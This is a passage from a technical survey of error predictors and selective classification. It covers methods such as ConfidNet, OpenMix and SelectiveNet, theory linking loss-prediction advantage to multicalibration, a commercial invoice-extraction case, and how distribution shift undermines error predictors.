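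On ImageNet, by contrast, AUPR-Error fell from 15.8% with cross-entropy to 10.3% with the steep slope loss. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the other predictors' tendency to approve every answer. That explanation can't be right, because ranking the answers at random would score 16.1%, the error rate. At that error rate, no ranking with an AUROC of 73.7% can have an AUPR-Error below about 24%. The figures would make sense if the calculation had ranked the answers in reverse, so the AUROC is more trustworthy.

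The steep slope loss made little difference on small datasets. On MNIST, with the threshold set to keep 95% of the right answers, the predictor trained with this loss accepted 2.2% of the errors, compared with 3.3% for TCP. The network made only 90 errors, so the difference is one image. AUPR-Error was lower than with TCP on MNIST (40.9% against 45.9%) and slightly higher on CIFAR-10 (50.3% against 49.9%). The loss makes better use of training-set errors when there are many of them, but those errors are still on images the base model was trained on.

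### Training for different error rates

Qu and colleagues let the error rate vary during training, so that the predictor cannot rely on most answers being right. They split the training images into two pools. In each round, they draw an ordinary batch from one pool and a test batch from the other, in which the share of right answers is a random number between 0 and 100%. The predictor's parameters φ then change in three steps:

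1. Compute the loss on the ordinary batch and take a trial step: φ′ = φ − α∇L_train(φ).
2. Compute the loss of the trial version φ′ on the test batch.
3. Discard φ′ and update the original φ to reduce the sum L_train(φ) + L_test(φ′).

For a small step size α, the second term is approximately

L_test(φ) − α ∇L_test(φ) · ∇L_train(φ)

The product of the two gradients is large when they point in the same direction, so training favours changes that help at both error rates and discourages changes that lower the loss only because most answers in the ordinary batch are right. Every second round, the two batches differ in the kind of image instead of the error rate. Qu and colleagues form these batches from six clusters of images, grouped by the averages and spreads of their features.

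Adding the full method to ConfidNet raised the AUPR-Error from 45.89% to 47.05% on MNIST and from 49.94% to 50.30% on CIFAR-10. The MNIST gain is well within the 3.8-point spread that Corbière and colleagues measured across repeated training runs of ConfidNet on that dataset. The gain was much larger on ImageNet, where Qu and colleagues added the method to the steep slope loss and raised the AUROC from 73.7% to 78.6%.

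The largest gain was in depth estimation on city street scenes, where the AUROC rose from 0.849 to 0.933. Varying only the error rate raised it to 0.908. Replacing the trial step with joint training gave 0.867, so most of the gain came from the trial step. On the driving dataset where the model was right 99.8% of the time, the AUROC rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. A test batch with 50% errors still draws them from the same small pool, and changing the proportion of errors does not make them more like errors on new images.

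### Artificial errors

Another option is to create examples on which the model ought to be unsure. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) starts from outliers, which are unlabelled images that belong to none of the model's classes. An existing method, Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it sees an outlier. This helps detect new classes but makes errors on familiar classes harder to detect. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the share of errors accepted, at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, rose from 30.2% to 38.8%. Zhu and colleagues found that the method also lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions, bringing it closer to the model's confidence in wrong ones.

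OpenMix instead gives the classifier an extra class for "reject" and blends each outlier with an ordinary training image, pixel by pixel:

mixed image = λ × training image + (1 − λ) × outlier

The target label is blended in the same way. If λ is .7 and the training image shows a cat, the target is .7 for "cat" and .3 for "reject". The classifier learns to be less certain about images between a clear cat and something unknown. In use, the system ignores the reject class and takes the MCP over the original classes.

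The table shows the results for two networks. The AURC is in thousandths, and the other figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 94.30 | 90.13 | 9.52 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | OpenMix | 94.98 | 92.09 | 6.31 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | Ordinary | 95.91 | 93.14 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | OpenMix | 97.16 | 94.81 | 2.32 |
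| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 73.30 | 84.91 | 89.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | OpenMix | 75.77 | 85.83 | 73.84 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | Ordinary | 80.76 | 88.50 | 46.84 |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | OpenMix | 82.63 | 89.06 | 39.61 |

OpenMix retrains the classifier, so it can't be added to a frozen base model. Retraining also changes which errors the classifier makes, and part of the improvement in AURC comes from higher accuracy. OpenMix needs both the reject class and the blending. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the reject class alone left the AURC at 9.55, and blending without a reject class worsened it to 12.38.

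Zhu and colleagues compared OpenMix with ConfidNet only on VGG-16, because they consider ConfidNet unusable for models with high training accuracy. "Unusable" is slightly too strong. If the model made no training errors, ConfidNet would still learn to imitate the maximum class probability (MCP), but it would add nothing to it. On VGG-16, OpenMix had an AUROC of 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 92.1% and 87.2% for ConfidNet.

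The mixed images do not look much like the photographs a classifier gets wrong in use. Zhu and colleagues write that misclassified examples would be the best material, and they blend the outliers with training images to make them more like such examples. Random noise also worked as an outlier, though not as well as real pictures. This suggests that the method helps mainly by making the classifier less certain about atypical images, and less by imitating real errors.

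Whether artificial errors resemble real ones matters more when a predictor learns directly from the artificial ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested how well classifiers could find the step that caused the failure in 468 failed runs of AI agents, 148 with a planted error and 320 with a natural one. A classifier that read the words of each step found 64.2% of the planted errors and 58.1% of the natural ones, though the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. The clearer difference is that reading the words helped to find planted errors, compared with seeing only the structure of each step, but did not help to find natural ones. Planting an error apparently leaves traces in the wording, and a predictor trained on planted errors could learn those traces instead of the signs of a real mistake. The same doubt applies to errors that developers provoke by corrupting or attacking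 the input.

### Language models and very accurate models

A generative model can supply more errors by answering the same question repeatedly. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) used this approach to train a verifier, an error predictor that judges a language model's written solutions. It trained the generator for only two passes over the problems, then trained the verifier on the generator's solutions. Keeping the two models separate made it possible to limit the generator's training and prevent overfitting. A generator that has not memorised the problems still makes mistakes on them, and these resemble its mistakes in use more closely than the few training errors of a fully trained classifier do. But many wrong solutions to one problem are less informative than the same number spread across different problems.

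A stronger language model makes fewer mistakes for an error predictor to learn from. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) trained small classifiers to predict a language model's errors from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its input. The classifiers' gains over simpler scores were especially visible for models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, which make more errors than larger ones.

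One way around the shortage of errors is to use a score that doesn't need any. *RAT* (2025) uses the robust radius, which is how far an input has to move before the model's answer changes. A small radius makes an input suspect even if the model has never been wrong on a similar one. *RAT* also trains the classifier to make the radius more informative. This needs no extra data but, like OpenMix, it changes the base model.

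Error predictors for very accurate models are also hard to test. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts which type of failure a robot will have, but it excludes the LIBERO-10 benchmark from that evaluation because the robot fails too rarely there. Even with the rarest types merged, the smallest groups contained only 6 to 16 failures, so a single failure would change a group's accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points.

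## Whether an error predictor can beat the model's own confidence

Even with unlimited errors to learn from, an error predictor can improve on the base model's own confidence only if that confidence omits some information about whether the model is wrong. Chow's rule describes the case where no such information is missing.

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a fixed loss d. If the model's answer has probability η of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − η, so the system should answer when 1 − η is below d. With d = .2, it answers when η is above .8. A system that has to keep a fixed coverage also needs only η. If it answers an input with η = .7 and withholds one with η = .9, swapping the two keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors by .2. Answering the inputs with the highest η therefore minimizes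 expected errors at that coverage.

If the softmax values were the true class probabilities for each input, MCP would equal η, and no second predictor given the same input could rank the answers better. A second predictor can do better only if the softmax values differ from the true probabilities or if it has information that the base model lacked.

Calibration alone does not make a model's probabilities correct for each input. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that a predictor that always outputs the average is also calibrated.

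### The loss that a model's own probabilities imply

Gollakota and colleagues asked when a second model can predict the base model's loss better than the base model's own output does. They worked mainly with two classes, 0 and 1, and a base model that outputs p, the probability that the label y is 1. Take the squared loss, (y − p)². If p were the true chance, the label would be 1 with probability p, for a loss of (1 − p)², and 0 with probability 1 − p, for a loss of p². The expected loss would be

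p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Gollakota and colleagues call this the self-entropy predictor, because the same calculation for the cross-entropy loss gives the entropy of the model's output. A plainer name is the model's self-estimate. It requires no training, so it is the natural baseline for a trained loss predictor, which is an error predictor whose target is the size of the loss. The advantage of a loss predictor LP is the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the self-estimate:

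advantage = E[(loss − self-estimate)²] − E[(loss − LP)²]

Suppose a base model gives everyone a probability of .9 that the label is 1. Half the population is in group A, where the label is always 1, and half is in group B, where the label is 1 for 80% of people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the label is 1 | 1.0 | .8 |
| Model's probability | .9 | .9 |
| Self-estimated squared loss | .09 | .09 |
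| Real average squared loss | .01 | .17 |

In group B, the loss is .01 for the 80% of people with label 1 and .81 for the other 20%, which averages .17. The self-estimate is correct for the population as a whole, since .01 and .17 average .09, but it is off by .08 in each group. A loss predictor that sees the group can output .01 and .17, and its advantage is .08² = .0064, which reduces the total error from .0576 to .0512. The reduction is small because nobody can tell from the group alone which people in group B have label 0.

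If the developer corrects the model's probabilities to 1.0 and .8, the self-estimates become 0 and .16. These equal the actual average losses, so the loss predictor can't improve on them.

### Calibration within subgroups

The uncorrected model is calibrated, since it always outputs .9 and 90% of the labels are 1. It is not calibrated within either group. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every subgroup that a chosen class of tests can pick out. A test c gives each input a number between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of

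|E[(y − p) · c]|

over all tests in the class. A test that gives 1 to group A and 0 to group B has the value .5 × .1 = .05. If the tests can use only p, none of them can tell the groups apart, and the multicalibration error is 0.

The choice of subgroups therefore matters, as does the information the tests can use. Gollakota and colleagues match each kind of test with a kind of loss predictor. A loss predictor given only the model's prediction p can beat the self-estimate only if the model violates ordinary calibration. One that is also given the input can use violations of multicalibration. One given further features, such as the base model's hidden layers or a doctor's notes, can use violations that show up only in those features.

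### The theorem and its key step

Take a set F of loss predictors, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Each predictor f in F corresponds to a test, c = (f − self-estimate) × H′(p). Here H(p) is the self-estimate as a function of p, and H′(p) is its derivative, which is 1 − 2p for the squared loss. The theorem then bounds the multicalibration error for these tests from both sides:

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

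The set F′ also contains blends of each predictor in F with the self-estimate. If F contains only the predictor that outputs .01 and .17, the multicalibration error in the example is .0064, and the two bounds are .0032 and .08. The bounds are far apart, so the theorem does not give the exact multicalibration error for a given advantage. But the advantage can be zero only if the multicalibration error is zero, and vice versa.

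The proof depends on an identity. Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and therefore

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The left side is the error of the self-estimate, and the right side is the error of the probability times a weight that depends only on p. So any feature that helps predict the error of the self-estimate also shows where the probabilities are wrong.

To get from an advantage to a failed test, write the loss predictor as the self-estimate plus a correction δ. Expanding the squares gives

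advantage = 2E[δ(1 − 2p)(y − p)] − E[δ²]

The last term can only lower the advantage, so an advantage of α requires the first expectation to be at least α/2. The model's probabilities are therefore off by at least α/2 on the test δ(1 − 2p). In the example, δ is −.08 in group A and +.08 in group B, and 1 − 2p is −.8. The label exceeds p by .1 on average in group A and falls short by .1 in group B, so the product is .0064 in both groups.

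Conversely, if the same expectation equals β for some δ between −1 and 1, then adding βδ to the self-estimate gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β². With δ = −1 in group A and +1 in group B, β is .08, so adding .08δ to the self-estimate of .09 gives exactly .01 in group A and .17 in group B.

### Blind spots, and what an advantage does for ranking

The weight 1 − 2p is zero at p = .5. A model that always outputs .5 has a squared loss of .25 whatever the label, so its estimate of its own loss is correct. Its probabilities could still be badly wrong, for instance if every label were 1, and no predictor of the squared loss could reveal this. Gollakota and colleagues suggest checking a model with several losses that miss different errors.

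This blind spot matters less for predicting whether an answer is right or wrong. If the model answers 1 whenever p is above .5, its self-estimated chance of error is 1 − p for those answers and p for the others, which is 1 − MCP in both cases. The weight is then +1 or −1 instead of 1 − 2p, so it does not shrink as p approaches .5. Gollakota and colleagues extend the theorem to losses of this kind, provided no fixed relabelling of the model's answers would reduce its loss. An image classifier would break this condition if answering "dog" every time it now answers "cat" would lower its loss.

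In the example, the model answers 1 for everyone and MCP is always 0.9, so MCP cannot rank the answers and its AUROC is 0.5. A predictor that sees the group gives group B a higher chance of error and reaches an AUROC of 0.78. If this predictor selects the cases at 50% coverage, the model answers only for group A and makes no mistakes, compared with a 10% error rate on a random half of the population.

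But a large advantage does not guarantee better ranking. Suppose another model gives .99 to answers that are right 90% of the time and .95 to answers that are right 70% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. An error predictor that outputs the true chance of error has an advantage of .035, more than three times the .01 that the group predictor has on right-or-wrong errors. It still ranks the answers in the same order as MCP, so it does not help a system that withholds the riskiest answers. If no predictor with access to certain information can estimate the chance of error better than 1 − MCP does, none with that information can rank the answers better.

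Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between advantage and calibration on two tabular datasets, covering credit card defaults and bank marketing. They defined 13 and 15 subgroups, respectively, by features such as occupation, education and gender, and measured the calibration error of the worst subgroup. The base models ranged from naive Bayes classifiers to neural networks, and all four kinds of loss predictor received the input as well as p. The advantage was larger for base models with a higher worst-group error. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated overall, and loss predictors gained almost nothing on them, even within single subgroups. The base models on which loss predictors did gain were poorly calibrated overall, so part of that gain may leave the ranking unchanged.

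### Joint heads, outside information and repair

The theorem explains why a joint head that clearly beats the self-estimate is a sign that the classifier is not yet optimal, and the difference between the two estimates shows where the classifier's probabilities are wrong. Gollakota and colleagues compare joint training to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network is useful during training, but by the end it should no longer be able to tell the two kinds apart. Similarly, a loss head may improve a classifier during training even if its output is of little use afterwards.

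The argument does not cover tasks where the base model gives no estimate of its own accuracy. For example, Segment Anything's masks do not come with an estimate of their overlap with the true mask. A head that predicts this overlap adds the missing estimate, so its success does not show a flaw in the segmentation model.

Information the model never received makes a bigger difference. Gollakota and colleagues describe an X-ray screening model trained on images from several hospitals. One of these hospitals may also have a patient's medical history and a doctor's observations. If groups A and B differ in their medical history but look identical on X-rays, then .9 is the true probability given the image. Nobody could improve the model using images alone, but a very simple predictor that uses the history would still have the advantage of .0064.

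By contrast, a probe on the base model's hidden layers has no information beyond what was in the input, so it can beat the model's own confidence only by using that information better than the output layer does. The probes of Chen and colleagues, for example, beat MCP only when the training labels were noisy. Features from another pretrained network, such as CLIP, are an intermediate case. They are computed from the same input, but that network was trained on different data and may have learned distinctions that the base model did not.

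An error predictor that beats the self-estimate can also help repair the base model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to use a failed test to update a model's probabilities and reduce its squared loss. In the example, moving the probabilities to 1.0 and .8 lowers the squared loss from .09 to .08. The answers do not change because both probabilities are still above .5. If only 40% of group B had the label 1, the repair would change the answer for that group to 0 and cut its error rate from 60% to 40%. An error predictor used only for abstaining would withhold those answers instead.

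If a classifier has only two classes and its answer is probably wrong, the other answer is probably right, but with a thousand classes an error predictor doesn't indicate which of the other 999 is right. This is one reason to keep the error predictor as a separate score for ordinary image classifiers. Another is that a developer may not be allowed to change the classifier's answers.

Repairing a model is more attractive when many users share it and care about different mistakes, because each would otherwise need a separate loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a single model whose self-estimates are nearly as good as the best loss predictor in a chosen class, for every loss in a large family. The algorithm needs a learner that can find multicalibration violations whenever they exist, so it doesn't make finding them any easier. The researchers conclude that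 building a useful loss predictor is at least as hard as auditing for multicalibration, but not much harder. In practice, a developer can do such an audit by fitting an ordinary regression to the losses and comparing its predictions with the model's self-estimates.

### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot approach the same question from selective accuracy. They define the gap at a given coverage as the difference between the accuracy of a perfect ordering and the accuracy that the system achieves. They bound this gap by a sum of five terms:

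- noise, where even the most probable class is sometimes wrong;
- approximation error, where the model does not choose the most probable class;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong inputs;
- sampling error, from testing on a limited number of examples;
- remaining slack, mainly from imperfect training and distribution shift.

For a frozen base model, an error predictor can reduce only the ranking error. This is the model's accuracy on the inputs with the highest true chance of being right, minus its accuracy on the inputs that the score accepts, where both sets are the same size.

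At 95% coverage, a perfect ordering for the two-group example would give an accuracy of .9/.95 = 94.7%, while accepting answers at random gives 90%. A predictor that uses group membership accepts all of group A and most of group B, and reaches 90.5%. The 4.2-point gap between this predictor and the perfect ordering comes from people in group B whose label is 0 and who cannot be told apart from the rest of the group. Compared with the perfect ordering, the predictor looks poor, though no predictor with the same information could do better.

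The terms can overlap. In the example, if the system accepts answers at random, the gap at 50% coverage is .10. The noise term and the ranking term are each .10, so their sum is twice the gap. Rabanser and Papernot call the sum an error budget, but the terms work better as a list of possible causes than as a measure of how much each contributes.

Their experiments support several items on the list. Larger networks came closer to the perfect ordering, and the gap was larger on images that human labellers disagreed about. They also tested two smaller versions of the language model Gemma 3 on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, using the highest probability for the first answer token as the score. The average gap over all coverage levels was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter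 of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. But they sorted the questions by how much humans and language models agreed on them, so some of the "noisy" questions may simply be hard.

### Why recalibrating the score is not enough

A recalibration that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the ranking error. In the two-group example, both groups have an MCP of .9, so any function of MCP alone gives them the same score. Separating them requires another input.

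Temperature scaling can occasionally change how inputs rank by MCP. Rabanser and Papernot give a three-class example in which one input has the logits −2, −3 and −3, and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their MCPs are .576 and .512, so the first input ranks higher. At a temperature of 3, the MCPs are .411 and .428, so the order reverses. A higher temperature gives the smaller logits more weight, which lowers the first input's MCP more because two of its classes are moderately close to the top one, while the second input has only one close class. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals need finely balanced logits and are therefore rare.

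Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores within an interval with a single value, so the answers in that interval become tied. This can lower the calibration error while removing information the system needs to choose among those answers.

### Models that leave something to predict

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a loss predictor can beat a trained network's own confidence. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images of each dataset. On the other 20%, they trained a small network that used the 512 features of the ResNet's penultimate layer to predict whether its answer was wrong. After every pass through the data, they measured the predictor's advantage over 1 − MCP on the test images.

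On CIFAR-10, the error predictor's advantage hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew a lot for the ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling. It stayed near its starting value for an ensemble of five networks and for self-adaptive training, a method that softens the labels of hard examples and adds an abstention class. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, the gains were larger still, except for the ensemble, where there was little room for improvement.

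This fits the theorem, because the networks with the worst ranking were also those whose errors a second model could predict. A large advantage remained after temperature scaling, which would have removed most of it if the ordinary network were simply overconfident by a similar amount everywhere. The features therefore probably contain information about errors that the probabilities miss.

Rabanser and Papernot report the change in advantage since the first pass, so a value near zero does not mean the advantage itself was zero. For the ensemble, they gave the loss predictor the average of the five networks' features. The features of separately trained networks need not correspond, so averaging them may have destroyed information that a better predictor could have used.

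They also prove that the ranking error is at most √(2 × largest advantage). The proof assumes that one of the tests marks exactly the inputs the system wrongly accepts or wrongly withholds. A small loss predictor may be unable to express such a test, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the bound.

### Selection heads against plain softmax

The network in *SelectiveNet* (2019) learns to classify and to abstain at the same time. It has a prediction head, an auxiliary head used only in training, and a selection head that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The system answers if this number is above 0.5. Training minimises the average classification loss weighted by the selection head's output, with a penalty if the network accepts a smaller share of inputs than a target coverage. The selection head does not learn from correctness labels.

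Suppose two images have classification losses of 0.1 and 2.0. If the selection head gives both a weight of 1, the average loss is 1.05. If it lowers the second image's weight to 0.2, the weighted average falls to 0.42. The penalty keeps the head from giving too many images low weights. The auxiliary head learns to classify all images, so that the shared layers do not overfit to the accepted ones.

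Feng and colleagues (2023) trained SelectiveNet in the usual way but ignored the selection head and ranked the answers by the prediction head's MCP. They reported clearly better results at every coverage level and on every dataset. SelectiveNet's benefit therefore seems to come from its training procedure, not the selection head's score. We would expect this from the theorem if the classifier is close to optimal for the features it shares with the selection head. But a selection head trained with a coverage target is only one kind of error predictor, so the result is weak evidence about predictors trained directly on errors.

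A larger comparison, *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024), tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tabular data. The methods included plain softmax, ensembles, ConfidNet, and SelectiveNet with and without its selection head. It also found that no method was best overall, and most differences were not statistically significant. Some of those differences may still be real, particularly on datasets with few errors, but a developer who switches from MCP to a trained method should not expect a reliable gain on a new dataset.

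### A predictor that sees only the image

An error predictor that never sees the base model's output can run first and save the base model's computation. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on held-out images to predict whether a GoogleNet classifier would get each one right. The classifier was deliberately weak, scoring 64.08% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 23.16% on CIFAR-100 and 19.55% on SVHN.

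A gain is plausible in this setting because the error predictor has a different architecture from the base model and may detect patterns that a poorly trained classifier misses. The theorem also suggests a better use for such a predictor, since a network that finds so many of the classifier's errors could help correct or replace it.

The scores Totakura and Chakraborty report are too high to be credible. Their classifier gets 6,408 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images right, so if the system answers 7,000 of them (70% coverage), its accuracy can be at most 91.54%. They report 91.51% for their predictor and an impossible 92.54% for its average with MCP. At 80% coverage the limit is 80.10%, but they report 81.10% for the average. Some of their figures for other methods on CIFAR-100 and SVHN also exceed the corresponding limits. Even the predictor's possible scores would require a network trained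 for only five passes over its data to rank correct answers above wrong ones almost perfectly.

A second experiment in the same study does not have this problem. Totakura and Chakraborty used the error predictor to choose which of a weak classifier's answers on unlabelled images should become new training labels. With 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, half of them used to train the error predictor, the final accuracy was 47.4%, a modest gain over the 45.6% of the best alternative. With 500 labelled images there was no gain (16.95% against 17.01%).

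### Reading invoices

Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023), in *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, describe a system that the software company Basware uses commercially to extract fields such as the invoice number, tax and total from PDF invoices. Six image models each produce a heatmap that marks where a field is on the page. The system processes an invoice automatically if the confidence scores for five important fields are high enough, and otherwise sends the invoice to a person. Its existing confidence score combined hand-written rules about the strength of the heatmaps with the number of models that agreed.

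Kivimäki and colleagues left the six models as they were and trained a separate confidence model on about 240,000 real invoices. It works in three stages:

1. For each field, a small convolutional network compares the six heatmaps and learns to predict whether the extracted value is correct. The output of its second-to-last layer gives 24 numbers.
2. These are combined with 27 statistics per field on the heatmaps and the agreement between the models. A gradient boosting model takes the resulting 255 numbers for all five fields and predicts whether every field is correct.
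3. A final function with three parameters converts this prediction into a calibrated probability.

Each stage used its own share of the invoices, with 10% left for testing. This avoids training the second stage on outputs that the first stage had already fitted to the correct answers.

The AUROC rose from 0.795 with the old score to 0.911 with the new one. At the precision Basware required, the system could process 73.2% of invoices automatically, up from 65.6%. That left about 1,800 fewer of the roughly 24,000 test invoices for people to check. The extra computation took about 0.1 seconds per invoice.

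The invoice system shows when a separate error predictor is worthwhile, but not that one can beat a model's own probabilities. The old score was a set of rules, and the six models did not output a probability that the whole invoice was correct. The new predictor could also use the disagreement between the models and how errors in different fields occur together. Kivimäki and colleagues did not test a simpler model on the same statistics, so it is unclear how much the convolutional networks added. They also left out multi-page invoices and those whose layout the system did not recognise, which may well be harder to judge.

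### The limits of a measured advantage

All the averages in the theorem are over the distribution on which the developer measures the advantage. A predictor that has learned the losses .01 and .17 for groups A and B keeps its advantage of .0064 if group B becomes more common, as long as the label rates within each group stay the same. If the two groups swap rates, the predictor is off by .16 in both, while the self-estimate is still off by only .08. The advantage becomes .0064 − .0256 = −.0192, so the trained predictor is worse than the self-estimate.

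A finding that no predictor has an advantage also holds only for the population tested. The corrected model, with probabilities of 1.0 and .8, passes every test on the original population. After the exchange, its probabilities are wrong in both groups, and a new loss predictor could improve on its self-estimate. A predictor trained before the exchange would have learned only that the self-estimate was right. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot count distribution shift as a separate source of the gap, and they found that the gap widened as shifts became more severe.

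## Why errors after a distribution shift can escape the predictor

An ideal error predictor outputs the chance that the base model is wrong, given the input:

e(x) = P(Y ≠ f(x) | X = x)

The base model f is frozen, so e changes only if the right answers change. In the two-group example, making group B more common left e the same for every person, but swapping the groups' label rates changed it for everyone. Whether a predictor can stay accurate after a shift therefore depends first on whether e stays the same.

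### What each kind of shift does to the target

Under covariate shift, which includes corruption and new populations, e stays the same, so a predictor that had learned e exactly for every possible input would remain exact. Its AUROC might still fall, because the new data may contain more inputs on which the model is about as likely to be right as wrong, but no other predictor with the same input could rank the answers better.

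A real predictor learns e only where it has data, because its training loss is an average over the training examples and does not penalise bad scores on other inputs. Two predictors that agree on every ordinary photograph can therefore disagree completely on photographs four times as bright, where their outputs depend on how each one extrapolates. The base model is also extrapolating on those photographs, so it is likely to make many of its new errors there.

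When the correct labels change, the model's chance of error on a given input can change too. If the blood-sugar limit for diabetes falls from 140 to 126, a classifier trained under the old rule still answers "no diabetes" at a reading of 130. Its chance of error at that reading rises from close to 0 to close to 1, so no fixed predictor that sees only the input can be right both before and after. Only newly labelled cases can reveal the change. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for language models that choose among fixed options, is designed for data that go through a series of shifts, each of which may be followed by a labelled batch. It updates the model only if the update improves accuracy on the new data without lowering it on the earlier data.

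New classes change the chance of error, e, for some inputs and introduce other inputs that the old data didn't cover. A classifier that can only answer "ape" or "bear" is always wrong about a clear photograph of a meerkat, so e = 1, but the old data contained no such photograph for the predictor to learn from. A blurred photograph that could only have shown an ape before the shift may now be equally likely to show a meerkat, so e rises from 0 to .5.

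### Inputs that share the same features

Many error predictors use the base model's internal features φ(x) instead of the input, so their score has the form g(x) = h(φ(x)). If two inputs have the same features, φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then g(x₁) = g(x₂) for every h, so more training data or a larger h cannot separate them. If the base model's answer depends only on these features, it is also the same for both inputs. When the inputs belong to different classes, at most one of those answers is right, but both get the same score.

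If h is smooth, inputs with nearly the same features get nearly the same score. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the scores of two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between their features.

The best score for a feature vector z is the average chance of error over all inputs that have those features:

e_φ(z) = E[e(X) | φ(X) = z]

The ideal score for a set of features is the average error over the inputs that share them. This average depends on how often each input occurs, so covariate shift can change it even when the error on each input stays the same. Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels mainly by the background. Among training photographs with "sandy" features, 98% show camels and 2% show cows. The classifier answers "camel", so the ideal score for these features is a 2% chance of error. Near a beach, 60% of photographs with sandy features show cows, so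 the ideal score rises to 60%. The correct label for each photograph has not changed, so this is a covariate shift in the photographs, but for a predictor that reads only the features, it is equivalent to a change of labels.

### A predictor that learned to look for blur

In practice, two different images rarely have exactly the same features, and some layer may well represent the background separately from the animal. But using that information may not have reduced the predictor's training error.

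Suppose all the images have the usual backgrounds before the shift, and most of the classifier's errors are on blurred images. The error predictor learns to reject blurred images. After the shift, 40% of the images have an unusual background, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. The table covers 10,000 images before the shift and 10,000 after it.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
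| Clear, usual background | 9,000 images, 90 wrong | 5,400 images, 54 wrong |
| Blurred, usual background | 1,000 images, 400 wrong | 600 images, 240 wrong |
| Clear, unusual background | none | 3,600 images, all wrong |
| Blurred, unusual background | none | 400 images, all wrong |
| Share of errors rejected | 82% | 15% |
| Selective risk | 1.0% | 40.6% |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Blur is still a sign of error after the shift, since the model gets 64% of the blurred images wrong and 41% of the clear ones. But most of the new errors are on clear images. The system rejects 10% of the images both before and after the shift, so an operator who monitors only how often it abstains would not notice the new errors.

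For a linear predictor, more training on images from before the shift would not help. Suppose one feature measures how unusual the background is and equals 0 on all of those images. The gradient of the loss with respect to that feature's weight is proportional to the feature's value, so it is 0 throughout training. If the weight starts at 0, it stays there, and the feature has no effect on the prediction even when it takes large values after the shift.

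A predictor may still catch errors after a shift, because those errors can leave the same traces as ordinary ones. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a frozen probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six language models under three controlled shifts. In *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025), an error predictor trained on one text collection lost little accuracy on others.

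### What a separate network can fix

The shared-features argument does not apply to a separate network that reads the raw input, because two different photographs are always different inputs to it. Such a network could recognise the cow on the beach.

Whether it learns to do so depends on its training data. A network trained from scratch on the same photographs would probably also rely on the background. A fine-tuned copy of the base model's encoder, as in ConfidNet, starts with features that already rely on it. In the blur example, there were no errors on unusual backgrounds before the shift, so a second network would have had none to learn from.

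Features from a network pretrained on other data are more promising, because that network may have seen cows on beaches. Another option is to collect errors from several sources. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models on the errors of security filters and tests them on datasets left out of training. Of the three methods that transferred most consistently, two beat the policy of always trusting the filter on 11 of 13 such datasets. Neither pretrained features nor errors from several sources help when the labels change.

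### A fixed threshold can mislead even if the ranking holds

Suppose a predictor catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the right answers. If the base model's error rate is r, the selective risk is

.2r / (.2r + .9(1 − r))

| Base model's error rate | Errors caught | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 80% | 62% | 12.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 74% | 27.0% |

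The predictor separates right answers from wrong ones as well in the second row as in the first. Its AUROC is unchanged if the scores of right answers and of wrong answers are each distributed as before. The risk is eleven times as high because there are more errors to miss. To bring the risk back to 1.2% while still accepting 90% of the right answers, the predictor would have to catch 98.4% of the errors.

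The stated probabilities also stop being accurate. With the same score distributions, the odds that an answer is right are the old odds multiplied by

(.60/.40) / (.95/.05) = .079

Answers that were right 95% of the time before the shift are right 60% of the time after it, and those that were right 99% of the time are now right 89% of the time.

An operator who knew the new error rate could correct for this. Under the same assumption, the operator can estimate this rate, r, without labels from the share s of rejected answers, since s = .8r + .1(1 − r) and so r = (s − .1)/.7. In the second row, the system rejects 38% of the answers and the formula correctly gives 40%. In the third row, it rejects 26% and the formula gives 23%, although the true error rate is still 40%. The estimate is too low when the predictor has become worse at catching errors.

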